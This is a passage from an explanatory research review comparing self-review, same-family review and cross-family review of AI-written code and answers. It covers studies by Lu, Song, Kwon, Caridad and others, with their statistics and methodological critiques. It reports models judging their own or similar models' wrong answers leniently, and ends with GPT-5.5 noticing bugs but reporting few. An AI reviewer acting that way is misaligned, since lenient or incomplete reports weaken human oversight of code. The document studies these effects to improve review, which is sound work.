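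Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. The adjustment does not account for some questions being harder for all models, because it assumes that each hypothetical independent model is equally likely to err on every question.

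Both studies found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' coding failures were more distinctive. In the programming study, the weaker models often made the same simple errors. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 solutions that were too slow, and the strongest models wrote none. The studies also define overlap differently, which matters because two programs can fail the same test with different outputs. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how much the latest models' coding errors overlap.

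### Checking answers from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues tested reviewing more directly by having models judge each other's answers. They used nine benchmarks, none involving code: Sudoku, logic formulas, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and four sets of questions on common sense or factual knowledge. Their appendix lists 21 post-trained models and 16 base models, but the main text mentions only 12 base models because it leaves out four from the Llama family. The main comparison of families uses the 21 post-trained models.

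The main measure is verifier gain, the precision of the reviewer's acceptances minus the generator's accuracy. Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the reviewer accepts, and $f$ the false acceptance rate. Then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a$$

The first two rows of the table differ only in the false acceptance rate. The third row has the same reviewer as the second but a more accurate generator.

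| Generator's accuracy | Correct answers accepted | False acceptance rate | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the reviewer accepts 54 correct and 24 wrong answers out of every 100, so precision is 54/78, or 0.69. Halving the false acceptance rate cuts the wrong acceptances from 24 to 12 and more than doubles the gain. If a reviewer accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones, the gain is zero.

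Lu and colleagues checked this measure against actual resampling. They tested all 144 generator-reviewer pairings of 12 models. In each pairing, the generator made up to ten attempts, stopping when the reviewer accepted one. The formula's predictions matched the measured improvements more closely as the number of attempts grew.

Self-review gave the smallest gains, same-family review somewhat larger ones, and cross-family review the largest. This order was clearest for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which gained almost nothing from self-review. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers in self-review and same-family review, but a slightly smaller share in cross-family review.

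These self-reviews took place in a new conversation, where the prompt told the reviewer to act as a teacher marking a student's answer. Self-attribution bias depends on the conversation presenting the work as the model's own, so it is unlikely to explain the poor results. Using a new conversation was not enough to make self-review useful.

### How much of the ordering comes from family?

For each reviewer, Lu and colleagues averaged the results separately over its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. These groups also differ in the strength of the generators. A strong model that reviews itself checks a strong generator, while its cross-family average includes much weaker ones. The third row of the table shows how a reviewer's gain can fall from 0.22 to 0.06 only because the generator is better and leaves less room for improvement.

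The false acceptance rates have a similar weakness. Lu and colleagues did not match the wrong answers for difficulty, and a strong model's errors come mostly from problems that are hard for it. The family ordering may therefore reflect difficulty as well as any tendency to accept familiar reasoning. A fairer comparison would give the same wrong answers to two equally able reviewers, one from the generator's family and one from another.

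The family labels are also imperfect. According to the model names in the appendix, all four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that learned from the output of DeepSeek's R1. Three of the four post-trained families have Qwen ancestry, so some cross-family pairs are related. This could make the measured difference between families smaller than it would be for unrelated models.

For 12 of the models, Lu and colleagues converted each solution into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculated how similar each pair of models' solutions were. Reviewers accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Across families, verifier gain was also lower when the solutions were more similar. Within families, the gains were too small to show a strong relationship.

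Measuring the probability that the reviewer assigned to the generator's text gave a similar result across families. This fits the idea from research on self-preference that judges favour familiar text. But models that write similar solutions may also be similar in ability, so this analysis doesn't fully separate familiarity from difficulty.

Post-training on reasoning strengthened the pattern. Lu and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training raised average accuracy on the tasks by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made models accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-review, but it increased the gain from cross-family review, especially for Qwen3.

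One explanation for the lower gains is that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched the generators' outputs for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". They found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already corrected the errors it can recognise has fewer left to find in a second review. However, Lu and colleagues identified checking only by its wording, and a comparison of four families cannot show that checking caused the lower gains.

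The effects of family difference and ability are also hard to separate in a method that doesn't ask the second model for a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable one model's answer was under a second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, this signal detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

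Gorbett and Jana conclude that a same-sized model from another family is enough for such questions, and that it need not be more capable. But size is a poor measure of ability. In their best same-sized example, Qwen 7B checked OLMo 7B with an AUROC of 0.90, but Qwen was right on 72% of the questions and OLMo on 56%. Their finding that AUROC on MMLU was not significantly related to the gap in ability supports their claim better. The second model's advantage was less consistent on TriviaQA, where the generator's own uncertainty sometimes worked better.

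### Making one model express the task in two ways

Another way to reduce shared errors is to have the same model express its answer differently. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with formal specifications, which are logical formulas that state which outputs of a program are correct for each input. A tool can automatically check a program against such a formula, but the check is of little use if the formula misrepresents the request.

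In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications from Qwen3.6-Flash, eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position existed, and only five were correct. Choosing the most common meaning would therefore select the wrong specification, and a program that wrongly returned −1 could pass the check.

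Dai and colleagues had the model write several specifications for a task, then cut each one into fragments in two ways. Each set of fragments became a small language, and the same specification had to have a different structure in each language. The model then wrote new specifications in both languages, and the system accepted a specification only if an automatic solver proved it equivalent to one in the other language.

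To see whether this reduced shared errors, they counted how many pairs of incorrect specifications had the same meaning. On HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, the rate fell from 25.2% for pairs written directly in an ordinary specification language to 21.9% for pairs written across the two new languages. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, it fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. These are averages over GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter with reasoning on and off.

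Unfamiliar languages could lower agreement simply by causing more varied mistakes, so lower agreement alone does not show that the method helps. But the accepted specifications also passed all the study's checks more often than those from the best alternative method, by 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench in relative terms. However, the method accepted a specification for only 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for choosing the most common meaning.

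How the languages differed mattered. When Dai and colleagues built each language from a separate half of the original specifications, without requiring different structures, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15%. The coding-agent experiment also suggests that changing the language is not enough on its own to prevent shared mistakes, since the circle mistake appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust.

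Both languages still came from the same original specifications. The method accepted an incorrect specification in 38.9% of its 216 failures. In most of these cases, none of the original specifications sampled was correct, so the fragments came from formulas that were already wrong. Writing the task in a second form can expose an unstable interpretation, but a consistent misunderstanding may remain in both forms.

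### What carries over to code review

In Ron and Nogueira's studies, models wrote programs but did not review them, while Lu and colleagues tested reviewing on material other than code. Even if two models would write the same bug, these results do not establish that either would miss it in review. A model that would have made the mistake itself might notice it after tracing an example, and GPT-4 sometimes recognised a bug in Gu and colleagues' experiment but dismissed it.

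Mistakes of knowledge or interpretation seem the most likely to carry over from writing code to reviewing it. A reviewer that treats the circle through three points as always the smallest one containing them would have no basis for flagging code that calculates it. The same reviewer could still catch a slip such as using the wrong variable, because it is inconsistent with the rest of the code.

Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that reviewing brought larger gains on mathematics and logic than on factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it, but checking a factual answer usually takes the same knowledge as giving it. Code review involves both kinds of checking. A reviewer can often tell from the code alone whether a loop skips the last item, but usually has to know the tax rules to tell whether a program applies the right one.

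Gu and colleagues found no evidence that models judged their own wrong programs less accurately than other models' programs, which may seem to contradict the family ordering. The models they tested dated from 2022 to 2024 and were not specially trained to reason. In Lu and colleagues' study, the older families also gained more from self-review than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. The disadvantage of self-review in code may therefore be larger for reasoning models, but neither study tested this.

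A developer choosing a second reviewer can reasonably start with a different model. However, a model coming from a different company is weak evidence that its errors are independent of the generator's, and the reviewer's ability still matters. The developer can measure both ability and overlap by giving candidate reviewers the same faulty code, including bugs the generator produced, and recording which defects each one finds.

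## 900 reviews of files with planted errors

Song ran a comparison of this kind on 30 files that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for *Cross-Context Review*: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, Claude planted five errors in each file (150 in total): a factual error, a contradiction, a problem that would arise in real use, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an omission. In a function that counts business days, for example, the planted error made the code exclude Sundays but count Saturdays.

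The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each file went through each of ten review conditions three times, for a total of 900 reviews. Song later excluded 14 failed sessions and 30 reviews of doubtful origin.

### Ten ways to review a file

The main score is *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

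$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision here is the share of reported problems that are real, and only the planted errors count as real. If a file has five planted errors and a reviewer reports four problems, two of which match planted errors, the reviewer has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 44%. The table gives averages over all reviews in each condition. "Request" means the instructions Claude used to write the file.

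| Reviewer | Conversation | Sees the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | New | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | New | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
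| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, second review | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Few pairs of rows differ in only one respect. Without the request, Claude and GPT-5.4 had the same prompt in a new conversation, but the two models also differed in reviewing ability and in the software that ran them. Claude's reviews in the original conversation and in a new one that included the request differ mainly in context. When Claude reviewed the file alone in a new conversation, it lacked both the earlier conversation and the request. That review differs from GPT-5.4's review of the file and request in both the model and the information provided.

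With a single review, Claude's F1 fell from 27.1% in the original conversation to 23.8% in a new one that included the request, then rose to 28.6% in a new one without it. If these differences are real, Claude's small overall gain seems to have come from withholding the request, not from starting a new conversation. Song suggests that a reviewer without the request has to judge the file on its own merits instead of checking it against the requirements. But withholding the request made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, and the size of Gemini Flash's gain depends on how one scores failed sessions.

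To test the differences, Song averaged the three reviews of each file and compared every other condition with Claude's file-only review. Song used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 30 file-by-file differences by size. For each comparison, it gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the two conditions were equally good. Song then raised the p-values to allow for making nine comparisons. Only Claude's second review in the same conversation was significantly worse (p = 0.011). GPT-5.4's lead was not significant after the adjustment (p = 1.00), and the difference between fresh-context and same-conversation review was not significant even before it (p = 0.26).

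With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 found 39.8% of the planted errors and Claude found 27.1%, but GPT-5.4's lower precision offset much of that lead, and the difference in F1 was not significant. A developer who would rather dismiss a few false alarms than miss a bug might still prefer GPT-5.4.

Gemini Flash, like GPT-5.4, came from a different company than Claude, but with the request it scored 8.3 points below GPT-5.4 and slightly below Claude's review in the same conversation. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Flash has an unadjusted p-value of 0.020, or 0.071 if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. This is suggestive evidence that the choice of outside reviewer matters more than whether the reviewer comes from outside.

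### Claude's lead on code

The averages combine code with prose, and the ranking differs between them. These are the F1 scores for four of the conditions, all in new conversations:

| Type of file | Claude, file only | GPT-5.4, file only | GPT-5.4, with request | Gemini 2.5 Pro, file only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 29.8% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 38.1% |
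| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% | 25.6% |

On code, Claude's fresh-context self-review came first because of its precision, which was 46.9% against 35.6% for GPT-5.4 with the request. GPT-5.4 found more of the errors, with a recall of 40.0% against Claude's 36.7%. Song suggests that the generator better understands how its own code works, and tentatively advises same-model review for projects that consist mostly of code.

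The scoring gives a reason to doubt that advice. A finding counts as false if it matches none of the five planted errors, even when it identifies a real bug that Claude accidentally left in the file. A reviewer from another family may be better at finding such bugs, which would lower its score. Reviewers from other families labelled 54.7% of their unmatched findings major or critical, while Claude did so for 28.2% of its own. Song did not check by hand how many of those findings were real.

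Some findings were certainly wrong. A keyword search attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false findings to gaps in their own knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the file did not exist. Reviewers from another family can therefore raise a kind of false alarm that the generator is less likely to raise, but it accounts for only about one in ten of their false findings.

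The ranking on code is also based on only ten files, and Song did not test it for significance. The fact that Claude planted the errors does not seem to explain the ranking alone, because Claude also planted the errors in the tutorials, where all six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions.

### What a second reviewer adds

A team that can afford two reviews needs to know how many errors the pair finds together. In the first run, Claude's file-only reviews found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%. If their findings had been independent, the expected share would have been

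$$\frac{56}{150} + \frac{64}{150} - \frac{56}{150} \times \frac{64}{150} \approx 0.64$$

or about 96 errors. The two reviewers missed 65 errors in common instead of the expected 54, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses, though differences in difficulty may account for some of that. The pair still covered far more than either reviewer alone.

Song compared this pair with others that used the same number of reviews. GPT-5.4 saw only the file in all of them.

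| Files | Two reviewers | Planted errors found together |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Claude fresh + Claude fresh | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| All 30 | Claude fresh + GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| All 30 | Claude same conversation, twice | 53 of 150 (35.3%) |
| All 30 | Claude same conversation + GPT-5.4 | 77 of 150 (51.3%) |
| 29 without a failed session | GPT-5.4 + GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| 29 without a failed session | Claude fresh + GPT-5.4 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

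Replacing one of Claude's two fresh reviews with a GPT-5.4 review raised the number of errors found by 21, a significant gain (p = 0.006). But GPT-5.4 was also better at finding these errors. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64, as many as two fresh Claude reviews combined. The mixed pair found only six more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.184). The experiment therefore does not show whether a different second reviewer helped because it missed different errors or because it was stronger.

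Pairing Claude with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a fairer way to separate the two, since their recall without the request was similar, but none of the three comparisons of pairs includes Gemini. Adding it as a third reviewer to Claude and GPT-5.4 raised the total only from 85 to 87.

The overlap between findings gives some further evidence. Song took all the errors found by at least one of two reviews and measured the share that both found. This averaged 52.2% for two fresh reviews by Claude and 59.9% for a fresh review and a same-conversation one. It fell to 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4 with the request, and to 36.5% between Claude and Gemini Flash with the request. Starting a new conversation did little to change which errors Claude found, and changing the model did more. The Flash figure overstates the effect of changing the model, because Flash found few errors, which limited the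 possible overlap.

In a smaller trial, three models from different families audited two C libraries from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and a software architect. Audits by the same model from two viewpoints shared 22.8% of their findings on average, and audits by two models from the same viewpoint shared 15.2%. Changing the viewpoint may therefore diversify a review almost as much as changing the model, at no extra cost. However, nobody checked whether the findings were real, and false alarms also lower the overlap.

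Song also repeated the comparison of pairs on ReaLMistake, a public set of errors in language models' answers, using reviewer models from early 2024. Adding a review by Claude 3 Opus to a model's self-review found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than adding a second self-review, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. This does not support the result for GPT-5.4, but the models and tasks differ too much for it to overturn that result.

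### The cost in false alarms

The pair totals count only the errors found, not the false findings that a developer also has to read. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, counted both for repeated reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 of the same 30 files. One fresh-context review produced an average of 2.6 planted errors found and 5.2 false findings per file. In the main variant with a second round, the reviewer asked questions about the file, got answers from a separate Claude session and reviewed the file again. This raised the errors found to 3.0 and increased the false findings by 62%, to 8.5. When the second review took place in another new conversation that saw only the file, the two reviews together produced 3.1 errors found and 9.7 false findings.

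Song attributes the extra false findings to reviewers inventing problems in the second round, when they are under pressure to report something but the easy errors are gone. That cannot explain the variant with the most false findings, because its second reviewer had no indication that there had been a first round. A simpler explanation is that each review adds its own false alarms, so two reviews produce more of them than one does.

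The scoring also exaggerates the decline. F1 fell from 37.6% for one review to 26.3% for two independent ones, partly because when both reviews found the same error, the second report of it counted against precision. With these duplicates merged, the average counts give a precision of about 34% for one review and 24% for two. The remaining drop is more a reason to filter the second review's findings than to skip the second review.

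### The March claim and its correction

The first version of *Cross-Context Review*, from March 2026, made a much stronger claim for new conversations. It reported an F1 of 28.6% for fresh-context review and 24.6% for same-conversation review (p = 0.008), and concluded that separating the two conversations caused the improvement. The p-value came from the first of three runs. The paper said that fresh-context review ranked first in all three, but the run-by-run scores in the October reanalysis contradict this:

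| Claude's review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, file only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| New conversation, with request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same conversation, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Fresh-context review ranked first only in the run used to calculate the p-value. Song excluded the third same-conversation run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody can confirm that a model produced them. Without that run, the gap between fresh-context and same-conversation review shrinks to 1.5 points. Including the third run would give an unadjusted p-value of 0.021, which is not significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

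The corrected version of *Cross-Context Review* keeps one claim, that a second review works better in a new conversation than in the old one. Even that comparison may be unfair, because the prompt for the second review in the same conversation told Claude to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. If Claude did so, it would have left out errors already on its first list, and scoring only the second list would count those as missed.

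These results do not contradict the finding by Khullar and colleagues that models rate their own wrong patches more leniently in the conversation that produced them. Rating a patch is a different task from listing the errors in a file, and Claude planted its errors deliberately rather than mistaking them for correct code. Song's data give no good evidence that starting a new conversation, by itself, helps a model find more errors.

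### How far to trust the scores

An automatic matcher decided whether a finding corresponded to a planted error. It gave three points for naming the right line, up to four for shared keywords, and one for the right type of error. It accepted any finding with at least two points, so a complaint about something else on the right line could count as a success. Song did not check the matches by hand.

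The choice of matcher can change the results more than the choice of reviewer. *More Rounds, More Noise* used a matcher that handled Korean word endings better. Fresh-context review then had an F1 of 37.6% and a recall of 52.9%, compared with 28.6% and 27.1% in the October paper. The newer figures come from new reviews, but Song reports that rescoring the original ones gives comparable values. The nine-point difference in F1 is more than twice GPT-5.4's lead over Claude. The matcher could also affect some reviewers' scores more than others, because 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English while the answer key was in Korean.

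The records also have gaps. The 360 Claude reviews survive only as summaries that the coordinating Claude session wrote into files. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and there is no record of which directory that was, though nothing in its findings suggests that it saw the answer key. All three papers are by a single author, and the two from March had not been peer-reviewed when the October paper reused their data. Song discloses all of these problems, and such disclosure also led to the correction of the March result.

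Even with better records, the use of planted errors would limit the experiment. Claude presumably knew that Saturday is not a business day when it planted that bug, so a later Claude session had the knowledge to find it. Self-review may therefore look better in this test than it would on errors Claude makes unintentionally, such as misreading a requirement in a real pull request.

### A result withdrawn after a correction for clustering

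Claude's fresh-context reviews found 56 planted errors in the first run, 37 in the second and 29 in the third, although the design had not changed. With so much variation, it matters how a test treats repeated reviews. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) withdrew a result that depended on treating them as independent.

Kwon planted defects in eight code files and had Codex review each file for logic errors and Gemini review it for security problems. In the first arrangement, each reviewer made one pass. In the second, each reviewer then saw the other's list and revised its own. In the third, each reviewer made a second pass without seeing the other's list. Kwon also compared these arrangements with an outside review tool called octo. Each arrangement had 24 runs, three per file.

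| Arrangement | Runs that found the planted defect |
|---|---|
| One pass | 14 of 24 |
| Two passes, other reviewer's list shown | 18 of 24 |
| Two passes, other reviewer's list hidden | 22 of 24 |
| octo | 9 of 24 |

Two differences, 22 against 14 (p = 0.017) and 18 against 9 (p = 0.019), appear significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions. The test assumes 24 independent runs. But all three reviews of a file will probably find a defect that is easy to see, and all three may miss one that is hard to see. The three runs agreed in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and arrangement. Counting such clustered runs as separate evidence makes a result look more certain than it is.

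Kwon corrected for this by treating the file as the unit of analysis. For the comparison of 22 with 14, the differences in successful runs were 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 for five files and zero for the other three, a total of 8. If the two arrangements were equally good, each difference could just as easily have gone the other way. Five differences can have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of plus and minus signs, and only two, all plus and all minus, give a total as far from zero as 8. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625. The same method raised the p-value for the comparison with octo to 0.109. After a further adjustment for making four comparisons, the lowest p-value was 0.25.

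Most of the lead of 22 runs over 14 was already present after the first pass. The two arrangements with a second pass used identical prompts for the first, but found the defect in 15 and 20 runs at that stage. The second pass raised these counts to 18 and 22 and lost no earlier successes. All five added successes were on the same file.

Kwon originally claimed that showing each reviewer the other family's list improved detection. That claim would not hold even without the correction, because reviewers did at least as well when they could not see the list. Eight files are too few to detect anything but a very large effect, so the correction does not prove that a second pass or a second model family is useless. Kwon estimates that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 files, and that more repetitions on the same eight would not solve the problem.

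Kwon used few files but scored the reviews carefully. Kwon kept a clean copy of every file except one, and derived an answer key from the differences between the clean and faulty versions. Rescoring 72 runs with that key changed no verdicts. Song's experiment used more files but had looser criteria for counting an error as found.

Kwon also describes a single trial in which Codex and Claude Opus reviewed the same change to a project with the same prompt, but only Opus, which Kwon describes as the same-family reviewer, could run code. Each reported problems that the other missed, and four findings about how the software installs came only from Codex. Opus also used 251,000 tokens, while Codex used 129,000. Each reviewed the change only once, so some of the apparent difference between families may be ordinary variation between runs of one model. The trial is not enough to decide whether a team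 adding one review should choose a model from another family or a reviewer that can run the program.

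## Claude and GPT reviewing each other's pull requests

Claude may find errors it planted deliberately more easily than errors it makes by accident. *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) tested reviewers on accidental errors from real pull requests. Caridad, who works at Greptile, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, collected 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by OpenAI's Codex. The answer key was about 1,500 comments describing verified bugs in these pull requests.

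Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every pull request three times, Claude through the review command in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 through the review command in Codex. A language model then matched their comments to the answer key. Caridad reports average recall only for severe bugs, meaning those graded critical or high, the top two of the three grades in Greptile's *Changelog* (2026).

Caridad concludes that each model found a larger share of the severe bugs in the other's code than in its own. GPT-5.5 was also the better reviewer of Claude Code's pull requests, and Opus of Codex's. The reviews took place outside the conversations that produced the code, so the leniency that Khullar and colleagues observed within a conversation is unlikely to explain these results.

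A model's "own code" may include code by other models of the same family, because Caridad attributed pull requests using traces that do not always name a model version, such as a co-author line, a title prefix or a branch name. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not accept a branch name as sufficient evidence of authorship, because users can choose any name and false matches are common. Misattributed pull requests would tend to hide a real difference between how a model reviews its own code and how it reviews another model's.

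### What a two-by-two comparison separates

Differences in the difficulty of the bugs or in the ability of the reviewers can look like an effect of authorship. Testing both reviewers on both sets of code makes it possible to remove these two effects. The *pairing gap* is the average recall on the other model's code minus the average recall on the model's own code:

$$\text{pairing gap} = \frac{R_{\text{GPT on Claude}} + R_{\text{Opus on Codex}}}{2} - \frac{R_{\text{Opus on Claude}} + R_{\text{GPT on Codex}}}{2}$$

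Both averages in the formula include each reviewer once and each set of code once, so general differences in reviewer skill and code difficulty cancel out. Suppose GPT-5.5's detection rate is 10 percentage points higher than Opus's on both sets of code, and both models' rates are 5 points lower on Codex's code than on Claude's. Opus might find 50% of the bugs in Claude's code and 45% in Codex's, while GPT-5.5 finds 60% and 55%. A team that switched from Opus to GPT-5.5 to review Claude's code would find 10 points more of the bugs and might attribute the gain to using a different model family. But both averages are 52.5%, so the pairing gap is zero. If each model also found 8 points fewer of the bugs in its own code, the gap would be 8 points.

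The method assumes that a reviewer's general advantage is the same on both sets of pull requests, but Claude Code and Codex did not work on the same tasks in Caridad's data. If GPT-5.5 were especially good at reviewing Python, and Claude's pull requests contained more Python, the pairing gap would be positive even if authorship made no difference.

### Two possible sizes for the gap

The four recall figures in Caridad's main chart are 60.0%, 62.0%, 53.7% and 50.5%, in that order. Text copies of the post omit the labels that match each figure to a pairing, and the post's prose doesn't repeat the figures. The table shows three possible ways to match them.

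| Basis for the assignment | Opus on Claude's code | GPT-5.5 on Claude's code | Opus on Codex's code | GPT-5.5 on Codex's code | Pairing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caridad's conclusions | 50.5% or 53.7% | 60.0% or 62.0% | 60.0% or 62.0% | 50.5% or 53.7% | 8.9 points |
| Order of the figures, grouped by author | 60.0% | 62.0% | 53.7% | 50.5% | 2.6 points |
| Order of the figures, grouped by reviewer | 60.0% | 53.7% | 62.0% | 50.5% | 2.6 points |

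Caridad's conclusions can all be true only if the two highest figures are for reviews of the other model's code. Those reviews then average 61.0%, against 52.1% for the models' reviews of their own code. Under the second assignment, GPT-5.5 still did better on Claude's code and Opus on Codex's, but Opus would have found more bugs in Claude's code than in Codex's, contrary to the post's main claim. The third assignment supports the main claim, but Opus would have done better on both sets. The third also fits badly with Caridad's figures for types of bug, which imply an overall recall of about 56% for each reviewer.

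All three assignments favour review by the other model, but a small advantage could be due to chance. Caridad gives neither the number of severe bugs nor any confidence intervals, so the standard error can only be estimated roughly. If half of the 1,500 bugs were severe, these were split evenly between the two sets, and each review of a bug succeeded or failed independently, the standard error of the pairing gap would be about 2.6 points. Chance could then easily produce a gap of 2.6 points, but would hardly ever produce one of 8.9. The true standard error could be smaller, because Caridad averaged three runs, or larger, because some bugs share a pull request.

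A smaller experiment applied the same design to programs with tests. In August 2026, a blogger writing as clementzach had two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, solve about 400 short Python problems and review both sets of solutions. A regression on 535 reviews of faulty programs estimated separate effects for the author, the reviewer, the reviewer's system prompt, and whether author and reviewer were the same model. If $p$ is the probability that a reviewer reports a bug in a faulty program, the regression has the form

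$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{base} + \text{author} + \text{reviewer} + \text{prompt} - 0.385\,[\text{same model}]$$

The bracket is 1 when a model reviews its own code and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient is −0.385 (95% confidence interval −0.620 to −0.150), so the odds of reporting the bug were about a third lower when a model reviewed its own code. With a system prompt that called for caution, the fitted detection rates were 23% and 26% for the models' own programs and 30% and 35% for each other's. A prompt that encouraged creativity instead raised the log-odds by 0.174, a little under half the effect of switching from a model's own code to the other model's.

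This is some support for a disadvantage in self-review, but the regression covers only faulty programs, and a reviewer that objected more often to any unfamiliar code, correct or not, would produce the same result. The post also gives an overall recall of 12.1%, whereas the regression implies about 30%. After the reviewer had tried to fix the programs, the share that were wrong did not differ measurably between self-review and review by another model (p = 0.87). Reviews rarely changed whether a program worked, but after adjusting for the author, fewer programs were wrong when GPT-5.6 Luna had reviewed them than when Gemini had.

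### Do models miss the kinds of bug they produce?

To explain the pairing gap, Caridad sorted the bugs into eight types and argued that a model is more likely to miss the types it introduces most often. The first two columns of figures show how common each type was in each set of pull requests, and the next two show each reviewer's recall for severe bugs of that type. If Caridad is right, the model whose code contains more of a type should be worse than the other model at finding it.

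| Type of bug | Share in Claude's code | Share in Codex's code | Opus recall | GPT-5.5 recall | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing behaviour | 35.1% | 24.2% | 63.3% | 69.0% | Yes |
| Semantic intent | 21.4% | 27.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% | Yes |
| Error handling | 18.4% | 22.6% | 59.4% | 55.2% | Yes |
| Security | 9.4% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 72.4% | Yes |
| Performance | 5.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.1% | Yes |
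| Contract and schema | 4.7% | 5.2% | 46.6% | 50.2% | No |
| User interface | 4.3% | 3.6% | 57.9% | 59.3% | Yes |
| Build breakage | 1.7% | 2.8% | 58.8% | 82.4% | No |

Six of the eight types fit the prediction, including the five most common. If each type had an even chance of fitting, at least six would fit about 14% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive at best. It also holds only when one model is compared with the other. Missing behaviour was the most common type in Claude's code, yet Opus found 63.3% of those bugs, its second-best result. Both reviewers did worst on semantic intent, which requires judging whether the code does what its author meant.

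The mix of bug types explains little of the pairing gap. If each reviewer caught a given type of bug at the same rate whoever wrote the code, then, given how common each type is, Opus would find 56.8% of the bugs in Claude's code and 54.8% in Codex's, and GPT-5.5 would find 57.3% and 54.2%. The pairing gap would then be 0.6 points, less than a quarter of the smaller estimate and about a fifteenth of the larger one. If the rest of the gap is real, the models must differ in which bugs they miss within each type, or in something the types do not capture.

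The recall figures may be a result of the effect that Caridad uses them to explain, because each figure combines bugs from both sets of code. If Opus missed bugs in Claude's code for a reason unrelated to bug type, its recall would still fall most for the types most common in that code. Reporting each reviewer's recall by type separately for the two sets would settle this.

### Bugs that GPT-5.5 noticed but did not report

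In early tests, GPT-5.5 posted one or two comments per review and had very low recall, while Opus posted seven or eight comments. Caridad then instructed GPT-5.5 to aim for about seven to ten, and its recall recovered.

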